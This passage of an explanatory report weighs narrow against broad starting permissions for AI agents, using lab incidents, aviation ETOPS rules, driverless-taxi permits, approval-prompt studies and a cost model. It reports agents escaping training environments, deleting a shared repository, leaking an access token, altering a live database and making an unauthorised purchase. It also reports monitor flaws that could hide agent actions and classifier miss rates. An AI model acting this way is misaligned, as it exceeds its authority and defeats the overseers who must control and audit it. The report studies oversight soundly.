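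The restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra has lasted longer. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards. A model now needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and frontier training has no live internet access. The pauses of July and September each followed an escape, but OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back on test results alone.

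### Which restorations rested on a test?

A company can restore a permission because it has added safeguards, or because it has tested those safeguards and found that they worked. The two laboratories' accounts differ considerably in how much evidence of successful testing they include.

| What came back | Reason given | Was there a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RL environments after the April freeze | Repairs and a new certification | Yes, for each repaired environment |
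| OpenAI's long-running model | New monitor and further training | Yes, a replay of past failures, without published counts |
| OpenAI's cyber evaluations in early July | Repairs to known faults | None named |
| Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations | New monitor and stronger sandboxes | Partly: a search of past transcripts, but no published trial of the monitor |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | New rules for partners | A check before each run, without published results |
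| Most of Anthropic's paused RL | New monitor | None named |
| OpenAI's largest run on 28 August | New safety and security requirements | None named for the run itself |
| OpenAI's frontier training on 1 October | Offline environments, repairs and better monitoring | Yes, but agents broke out and OpenAI then made repairs |

The restoration of the long-running model's access is the best documented. OpenAI named the failures, tested the new safeguards on them, described some of what they missed, and restored only limited access. The early July restart has the weakest basis and preceded the worst incident. A single case can't show that a test would have prevented the attack, since a test of the known faults might well have revealed no problems.

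The October restart is harder to judge. Attacking the environment was a much more demanding test than checking that the requirements were in place, and OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that its agents escaped. But their escape showed only that the environment needed repair. The evidence that the repair worked would be stronger if new attackers, with as much time and computing power as the first, had failed to escape the repaired version.

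The companies also ran most of these tests themselves. In one exception, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit group, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI's observation that a monitored agent had behaved well was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

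The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it can't show whether the October restart was safe. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its products, but the groups hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to edit to remove sensitive information.

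## What do aviation and driverless taxis show about the two approaches?

Nearly all the cases of AI laboratories restricting or restoring permissions date from a single year, too short a time to show which rules work. One permission in aviation has been widened in steps since 1977, and driverless taxis have carried the public in American cities since 2020. Neither field has produced a controlled comparison of the two approaches, but both have counted failures for years, and in both a regulator can revoke a company's permission against its wishes.

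### How far may a twin-engine airliner fly from an airport?

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops, the pilots have to reach an airport using the other engine. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, therefore limits how far a route may go from a suitable airport, measured in minutes of flying on one engine. The basic limit has been 60 minutes since 1953. An airline that wants to go further, such as directly across an ocean, needs approval for extended operations, or ETOPS.

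The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit grew. The agency first allowed 75 minutes, over the Caribbean, in 1977. It allowed 120 minutes in 1985, so that airlines could fly from the United States to Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it added 207 minutes over the North Pacific, for flights that could not stay within 180 minutes because of weather or airport conditions.

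Each step needs two approvals. The first is for the combination of aircraft and engine, and depends on how often its engines have shut down in flight across the world fleet. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the design regulations, normally requires 250,000 engine-hours of service and sets a maximum shutdown rate for each step. CustomsMobile's copy, checked in September 2026, still has the 250,000-hour requirement. The second approval is for the airline, which normally has to gain experience at one step before it moves to the next.

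| Limit | Highest shutdown rate for approval, per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience | Rate above which an airline must investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 months with the aircraft and engine | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | For 207 minutes, an existing 180-minute approval | 0.02 (0.03 for 207 minutes) |

The required rate falls because the main danger is that the second engine stops before the aircraft lands. Let r be one engine's hourly shutdown rate, T the length of the flight and D the length of the diversion, both in hours. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is roughly:

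2rT × rD = 2r²TD

On a ten-hour flight, an engine shutdown rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours and a two-hour diversion give about a one in 10 million chance of losing both engines. A rate of 0.02 and a three-hour diversion give about one in 42 million. Because this simple calculation squares the rate, a modest improvement in the engines can offset a much longer diversion. The FAA based the 180-minute limit on its own risk model.

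The calculation fails if both engines stop for the same reason, for example because one mechanic made the same mistake on each. The FAA's guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), tells them to avoid identical work on both engines during the same maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they need a second qualified person and a check of the repair before the aircraft enters the remote part of its route.

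The 250,000 hours also give only a rough estimate of the shutdown rate. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, a fleet would have five shutdowns in that time, and by the 95% limit used for the refund agent, five shutdowns are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.042. The regulator therefore also considers what caused the shutdowns. The manufacturer generally has to find out why each engine stopped and list a repair that prevents a recurrence. An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get the 120-minute approval only if its listed repairs should bring the rate down to 0.02.

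A good engine record can't make up for other weaknesses, either. The aircraft needs three independent sources of electricity, and its cargo fire suppression must last for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes. These requirements are stricter than the weighted average in the AWS design. An airline with permission for diversions longer than 180 minutes must still plan routes within 180 minutes where possible, in line with the principle of least privilege.

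### Approval without a service record

The FAA soon allowed a faster route. In 1994 it issued conditions under which the new Boeing 777 could seek a 180-minute approval at its first certification, without the usual service record (Federal Register, 2003). Under this "early ETOPS" method, the manufacturer has to show that the new aircraft is free of the faults found in its earlier ones, fly diversions of the maximum length on one engine, and put the engine through a long test before taking it apart for inspection.

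The regulator requires more reporting in return. Under the rule, reproduced in a training sheet by ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair firms, the manufacturer must keep its system for reporting problems in place for the first 250,000 engine-hours. For twin-engine aircraft, the system must also stay in place until the engine shutdown rate is on target and the FAA considers it stable. Another method combines most of the tests with only 15,000 hours of service.

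Airlines got a similar shortcut. According to the FAA's 2008 guidance, most later approvals came under rules that let an airline skip the year of experience with the aircraft if it could show competence in other ways. Aviation is therefore a weaker argument for long probation than people sometimes assume, because its regulator accepted tests in place of experience once it knew from earlier aircraft what to test for.

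### What happens when engines stop more often

An airline must report every unplanned engine shutdown on its ETOPS aircraft within 96 hours, even if the flight stayed near an airport. Manufacturers must also report shutdowns, along with the average rate for the world fleet, under the regulation quoted by ARSA (2024). If the world rate rises above its target, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it. It can then order repairs or withdraw the ETOPS approval.

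The FAA is more patient with a single airline. If an airline's 12-month average exceeds the figure in the last column of the table, the airline has to look for common causes and submit its findings within 30 days. The FAA won't revoke the airline's approval for a high rate alone, because the fault may lie in the engine's design. If the cause is the airline's maintenance or procedures, the FAA can reduce the airline's diversion limit.

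Another reason for patience is that one event can sharply raise a small airline's shutdown rate. An airline with four twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulates 32,000 engine hours annually. One shutdown gives it a rate of 0.031 per 1,000 engine hours, which is above the limit for investigation at 180 minutes. Automatic demotion would penalize the airline for a single event that is weak evidence about the reliability of its engines.

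The retailer could use the same distinction. If its refund agent fails because the vendor changed the model, every customer of that vendor may have the same problem, and the retailer should find out whether others have seen it. If the retailer wrote a bad rule for matching customers, the restriction should cover that rule. In aviation, investigation can come first because the aircraft usually still has a working engine, but if an agent is deleting records, the retailer needs to revoke its permission before anyone looks for the cause.

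The number of twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA attributes much of the improvement to its own requirements. But engine makers had other reasons to build better engines, and nobody kept a group of airlines on the old rules for comparison.

### The airliners that started with broad permissions

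The FAA restricted airliners with three or four engines much less than those with two. It exempted three-engine airliners from the 60-minute rule in 1964, and for decades it had no comparable rules on how far aircraft with three or four engines could fly from an airport. In 2007 it tightened the rules for passenger flights that go more than 180 minutes from an airport.

The agency was responding to changed conditions more than to a particular accident. Remote airports were closing while flights over the poles increased, and a fire or a loss of cabin pressure can force a plane to land even when all the engines are working. Boeing analyzed 73 losses of cabin pressure at cruising altitude and found that 33 involved aircraft with more than two engines.

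Some operators objected that 35 years of experience had shown such rules to be unnecessary and too expensive. The FAA had to answer them, and it made several concessions. It exempted these aircraft from the special maintenance programme, delayed some requirements for years, and left cargo flights with more than two engines out of most of the rule because it couldn't justify the cost.

Airlines had to justify every extra hour that their twin-engine aircraft could fly from a diversion airport, but for three- and four-engine aircraft the regulator had to justify any new restriction. The lighter treatment wasn't arbitrary, since spare engines are a real advantage. But the objections show how a long period without incidents under broad permissions becomes an argument for keeping them, even when the conditions behind that record have changed.

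### California's permits and the fall of Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives driverless-car companies permits in stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission also has to approve taxi services.

FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes a version of these stages that the DMV proposed for heavy trucks. The proposal would require at least a million test miles before deployment, including at least 500,000 without a driver. The number of miles driven is weaker evidence than a failure rate. Even 500,000 miles without a serious crash would rule out only serious-crash rates above about one per 167,000 miles, which someone driving 12,000 miles a year covers in 14 years.

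Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was suspended less than eleven weeks after it was allowed to expand. On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

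On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The fleet cut could not have prevented this, because running fewer cars reduces the number of accidents but doesn't change how each car behaves in one.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It considered the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but hadn't pointed out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a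 false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Cruise withheld the information that mattered most for the permit. Another driver had caused the first collision, but Cruise's software then moved the car with a person underneath it. A regulator that didn't know this could easily have treated the crash as bad luck. The DMV might have suspended Cruise even after a full account, so the case doesn't show how much the concealment hurt the company. It does show that both approaches depend on whoever holds the logs to disclose what happened.

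### Waymo's freeway permission

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has mostly started narrowly. In Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, it first served a limited number of app users (WLRN, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, 2026). On freeways, it began with safety drivers, then carried employees, and finally took paying passengers (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). Paid freeway rides began in November 2025. A year later, Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, five of which had offered freeway rides.

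The freeway permission then changed several times in 2026:

- **April and May:** Six cars in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco drove into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct the software.
- **July:** Waymo began to restore freeway rides after an update.
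- **5 and 6 November:** Three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.
- **11 November:** The DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states.
- **19 November:** Waymo filed two more recalls, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts at all 4,488 of its cars. It was still working on the remedy for closed freeway lanes.

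Waymo had found the fault and restricted the right permission, but the fix it installed wasn't good enough. Its fix for cars passing stopped school buses may also have fallen short. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry because most of those cases came after the company said it had deployed its remedy. A company that restores a permission after a repair should therefore watch closely for the same fault.

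This was not visible in Waymo's average safety figures. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites the company's claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Someone counting accidents would therefore have wanted to restrict Waymo, even though its falling crash rate supported letting it expand.

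Neither figure includes the November construction-zone incidents, because there were no collisions. The DMV acted on near misses and was probably right to, since the next construction zone might have had workers in the lane. The most useful figure would be the share of closed freeway lanes that the cars handled correctly. Outsiders can't calculate it, because the reports include the failures but not the closures the cars avoided.

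The DMV's restriction was also narrower than the one on Cruise. It covered only driverless cars on freeways, so Waymo's taxis kept running on ordinary streets, and the company could still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) attributes the narrower scope to rules of April 2026 that let the DMV impose targeted restrictions. The problem on freeways therefore didn't force Waymo to give up all its other service, including the nearly 250 square miles in five cities that it had announced two weeks before the ban (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

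CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV wants Waymo to prove its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it lifts the ban. The FAA publishes a number that engines must reach, but the DMV hasn't published one for Waymo, so it's hard to know in advance what evidence will be enough.

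### How far the comparison holds

An AI agent differs from an engine in several ways that affect the evidence, and a driverless taxi is somewhere between them.

| | Aircraft engine | Driverless taxi | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast it changes | Slowly, and the regulator reviews major changes | With each software update | The vendor may replace the model within weeks |
| What counts as a failure | A shutdown, which regulations define | Crashes, plus errors that someone notices | Whatever the retailer checks for |
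| How much use it has had | Engine-hours | Miles, but not every kind of situation | Requests, but not attempts at fraud |
| Whether people try to make it fail | Very rarely | Sometimes | Often, if it pays them |

A year at each step makes little sense for an agent whose model may change three times in that year. The agent builds up cases much faster, but a record built quickly won't include the Christmas rush. Early ETOPS is a better model for a new version. The retailer could test the new version for every fault it has found in earlier ones, start with a lower refund limit, and check far more refunds than usual until the new version has a record of its own. The earlier version's record can count as part of the evidence, but a significant part of the experience should come from the new version, as the FAA requires for related aircraft.

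The problem of counting failures is harder to fix. Pilots notice when an engine stops, but nobody at the retailer noticed the double payments for almost three weeks. Tying a permission to a failure rate doesn't work if failures go uncounted. Counting is also difficult when vehicles run identical software, because three taxis in one closed lane may be one mistake repeated.

The largest difference between aviation and refund permissions is the risk of deliberate attacks. A higher refund limit can attract more fraudsters, whereas an engine doesn't become less reliable because its route is more valuable. For permissions that attract attackers, the retailer needs adversarial tests and a fixed upper limit as well as a good record.

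The structure of the aviation rules does carry over. The retailer could let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 alone while no more than two in 1,000 are wrong, and investigate if the 30-day average exceeds three in 1,000. The FAA similarly requires a world fleet rate of 0.02 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for a 180-minute approval, but investigates an airline at 0.03. If the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day, normally makes two errors, and develops a fault that adds five more each day, the average passes the retailer's limit on the seventh day, provided that someone is finding the errors. Irreversible actions would need a faster trigger.

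Staff should have to report each wrong refund within a few days, and finance should be able to read the logs without asking the team that runs the agent. Finance should also be able to reduce the limit to $20, or send one type of refund back to the clerks, without switching the agent off. The FAA and the DMV can both impose partial restrictions like these. But they are outside the companies they regulate, while in many organisations the manager who would have to restrict the agent is the one who promised the savings.

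## What does a narrow start cost?

The manager who promised the savings has an argument for widening permissions quickly, because a restriction costs money for as long as it lasts, even if it prevents nothing. Suppose the retailer spends 90 days collecting the 90,000 clean refunds that support a limit of one error a month. If a clerk can check 200 recommendations a day, twice as many as they could settle from scratch, the retailer needs five clerks throughout. At $200 per clerk per day, the evidence costs $90,000, and customers still have to wait for a clerk. If the errors those clerks caught would have cost less than $90,000, the retailer has wasted the money.

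Some faults also stay hidden until an agent has real access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. Agents deleted parts of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. A sandbox with no shared repository and no real token might have revealed none of this. A slow start can therefore delay such faults rather than prevent them, though the retailer would lose less if a fault appeared while the agent handled only 1% of requests.

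The value lost is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at business customers that adopted a mode with far fewer approval prompts, people using the mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned the mode at random, so the most active users may have switched first. More changes also don't necessarily mean better software.

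### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed public figures on how much freedom people give an agent. The study used whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Each API tool call was separated from the rest of its session. The researchers couldn't read the material themselves for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify it.

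In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic infers that beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who can refuse a step at a prompt has less need to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The product also asked for approval by default at the time, so some experienced users may only have been changing a setting they had never liked. People who found the agent unreliable probably gave up well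 before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo most changes.

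The 0.8% is also a share of calls, not tasks. If irreversible calls occurred at random, an agent that made 100 calls per task would make at least one irreversible call in 55% of its tasks.

### Can models handle more than people allow?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It offers three pieces of evidence:

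- The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
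- METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

The first point fits the claim, but users bringing larger tasks to an improving product could also explain it. The staff figures don't show that extra freedom caused the better results, because a better model would both succeed more often and need less help. The comparison with METR is the weakest evidence. Five hours is how long a person would need, while 42 minutes is how long the software ran, and Anthropic itself says the two aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which would be too low for the retailer to let an agent pay refunds.

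None of this evidence measures harm. Completing a long task and staying within one's authority are different abilities, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed. A proper test would randomly assign different permissions to similar users, then count both finished tasks and incidents.

Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if customers believe they are holding it back. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar claims, and they have the same commercial interest. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because a few labs hold most of the data on real use, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges. In a pilot, the company has let three outside institutions run their own studies of its usage data.

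Newer figures add detail but don't settle the question. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and the experts' sessions met the strictest test of success more than twice as often. An agent may therefore use more freedom well when an expert supervises it, which is an argument against giving every department the same permissions.

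### When people approve almost everything

A narrow start relies heavily on approval prompts, so it loses much of its value if people stop reading them. Anthropic has published two figures for the share of Claude Code permission prompts that users accepted. Its engineering post on how it built auto mode gives 93%, and its August 2026 announcement gives 97%. Neither post gives the period or the number of prompts, so the difference could be a real increase or just a different sample.

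A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will accept 99.9% of commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people refuse it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on a coding task, and the vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

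The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so a company's engineers might do better with their own database. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. But they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, whereas a developer may see hundreds of technical commands, nearly all of them harmless.

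Yan's participants took 142 seconds on average to approve all 18 actions, or about eight seconds per action. At that pace, one clerk could approve the retailer's 1,000 daily refunds in just over two hours, but would have hardly any time to open the orders. The five clerks in the $90,000 calculation cost more because they are expected to examine the orders.

Developers describe the same problem in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. Of those who answered the permission questions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may well overestimate how careful they are.

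Some prompts are also nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

### How auto mode replaces prompts

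Auto mode hands most approvals in Claude Code to software, which sorts actions in three steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the user can review and reverse them.
3. Everything else, including system commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. It makes a quick decision first and, if that decision is to block, considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

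The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has fetched. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and an attacker's text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

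Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error | Quick decision alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions that go too far could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. A manager who tells the refund agent to "clear the backlog" could similarly seem to have approved 300 payments.

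Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The company didn't assign the modes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so it can't explain much of that result.

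Ambiguous instructions are harder for automated permission systems to handle. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests that left the target or the possible damage unclear. According to Yan's summary, automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went too far. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends an isolated environment in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

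The default has nevertheless changed within a year. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code as read-only until the user approves anything more. By 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Administrators can turn auto mode off, but a company that leaves the settings alone now starts its agent with broader permissions than before.

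### Ways around the rules

Staff who find the approved agent too limited may use a personal account instead, or give the agent a colleague's password. The agent then has broad permissions that the company never granted, and the company has no log of its actions. If an incident follows, managers may restrict the approved agent further, which drives more staff away from it.

Good figures are lacking on how often people use personal accounts and shared credentials to get around restrictions. Palo Alto Networks found that many engineers log agents' actions under their own identities, but this doesn't show that they are evading a restriction. The best measurement from 2026 covers a milder workaround, loosening the approved agent through its own settings. Anthropic found in June that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some system commands run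 without a permission prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

These figures come from actual settings and use, so they are more reliable than a survey. But one click is enough to count towards the 62%, and the data don't separate employees evading a company rule from hobbyists working on their own computers. Anthropic published the figures as part of its case for auto mode. They show that many people will remove prompts when they can, but not how many would break a rule to do it. The payroll company Gusto, a customer, adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of permission prompts and were moving towards bypassing checks entirely.

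### Making a narrow start cheaper

Much of the loss from a narrow start comes from restricting everything equally. The retailer could let its agent look up orders and draft letters from the first day, since a clerk can discard a bad draft. Salerno and colleagues found that 98.1% of the practitioners they asked were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But reading can still be risky. In Anthropic's February study, retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 out of 10 for risk, while installing bug fixes on live websites scored 3.6.

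An agent can also have broad permissions inside a sandbox without asking about each step. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a snapshot, runs a command in the sandbox, and records what the command changed and where it tried to connect. A second model compares these effects with the user's request. The system then keeps the changes or restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

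Wu and colleagues tested their system on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems, including auto mode running on other companies' models. The new system blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks. Wu and colleagues built these tasks and ran each one only once, but their system also had the lowest harm rate on another benchmark, at 6.7% compared with at least 14.8% for the others.

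Restoring a snapshot can't retrieve anything that has left the sandbox, so the system blocks outgoing connections. Setting up a sandbox also takes work, and Anthropic notes that every new capability needs configuring. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

If a company asked for approval only of irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of Anthropic's sample, a person would see one prompt per 125 tool calls and might have time to read it. But fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In another part of Yan's experiment, participants first set rules for four kinds of action, which cut the prompts from 18 to about 11. When a prompt concerned an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who were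 asked about every action. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because participants who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts about it. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), based on assumed levels of fatigue, suggests that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

The 0.8% also doesn't apply to the retailer. If its agent handles a request by looking up the order, checking the return, paying the customer, sending a letter and closing the case, two of the five calls are irreversible. Requiring approval for every irreversible call would bring back most of the prompts. The retailer could instead let the agent pay small refunds up to a daily total and require approval only for large or repeated ones. If those make up 3% of requests, a clerk has 30 a day to check and can open the order for each one.

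## Which approach leads to less harm?

Paying a clerk to check 30 refunds a day costs little. Whether the retailer should start by paying clerks to check all 1,000 depends on what the checks prevent. The most important factors are how much one error costs and how soon somebody notices it, as a calculation with invented figures can show.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the refund agent takes N = 1,000 actions a day. It has a flaw with probability q = 0.2, and a flawed agent causes harm in a fraction p = 0.001 of its actions, or about once a day. Each harmful action costs the retailer L.

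With a narrow start, clerks approve every action for T = 10 days at c = $0.50 each, half the cost of the more careful checks in the earlier estimate. In the simplest version they catch every error, and the retailer repairs the flaw before it widens the agent's permissions. The only cost is then the trial:

NcT = 1,000 × $0.50 × 10 = $5,000

With a broad start, nobody approves anything, and a flawed agent keeps going for a detection delay of D = 10 days. The expected loss is:

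qNpDL = 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.001 × 10 × L = 2L

The two approaches cost the same when 2L = $5,000, so the break-even loss is:

L = cT/(qpD) = $2,500

| Cost of one error | Narrow start | Broad start, noticed after 10 days | Broad start, noticed after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $5,000 | $400 | $40 |
| $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| $25,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

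If each error costs $200, starting narrow means the retailer spends $5,000 to avoid an expected loss of $400, so starting broad is cheaper by $4,600. If each error costs $50,000, starting narrow is cheaper by $95,000. Noticing errors within a day instead of ten raises the break-even loss to $25,000 per error, so with good monitoring, starting broad is cheaper for many more kinds of action.

The double payments cost much less than this. The agent made about five a day for 20 days, so if each was for $50, the retailer lost about $5,000. With a 20% chance of such a flaw, the expected loss beforehand was only about $1,000. Starting with broad permissions was therefore reasonable, even though it turned out badly.

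The number of actions cancels out of the break-even formula, because a busier retailer pays more for its trial but also loses more without one. A busy retailer can run a shorter trial, though. Three days would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from a flawed agent. The trial would cost $1,500, and the break-even loss would fall to about $800, even after accounting for the flawed agents the trial misses.

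The least certain figure is q, because the retailer has to guess it before the agent starts work. If q were 0.02, the break-even loss would be $25,000. The formula also leaves out the value of speed. If a quick refund is worth another 50 cents in goodwill, the cost of the trial rises to $10,000 and the break-even loss doubles to $5,000.

One value of L can't describe everything an agent does. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists one case in which an OpenAI agent made an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 and another in which Replit's agent deleted a live database. The retailer should do the calculation separately for each kind of action, and may well find that starting with broad permissions suits small refunds but not changes to customers' bank details.

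### Failures too rare for a trial

Now suppose the harm is much rarer, with p = 0.00001. For example, a flawed agent that should correct one customer's record might overwrite everybody's, about once in 100,000 actions. The chance that a ten-day trial shows the flaw is:

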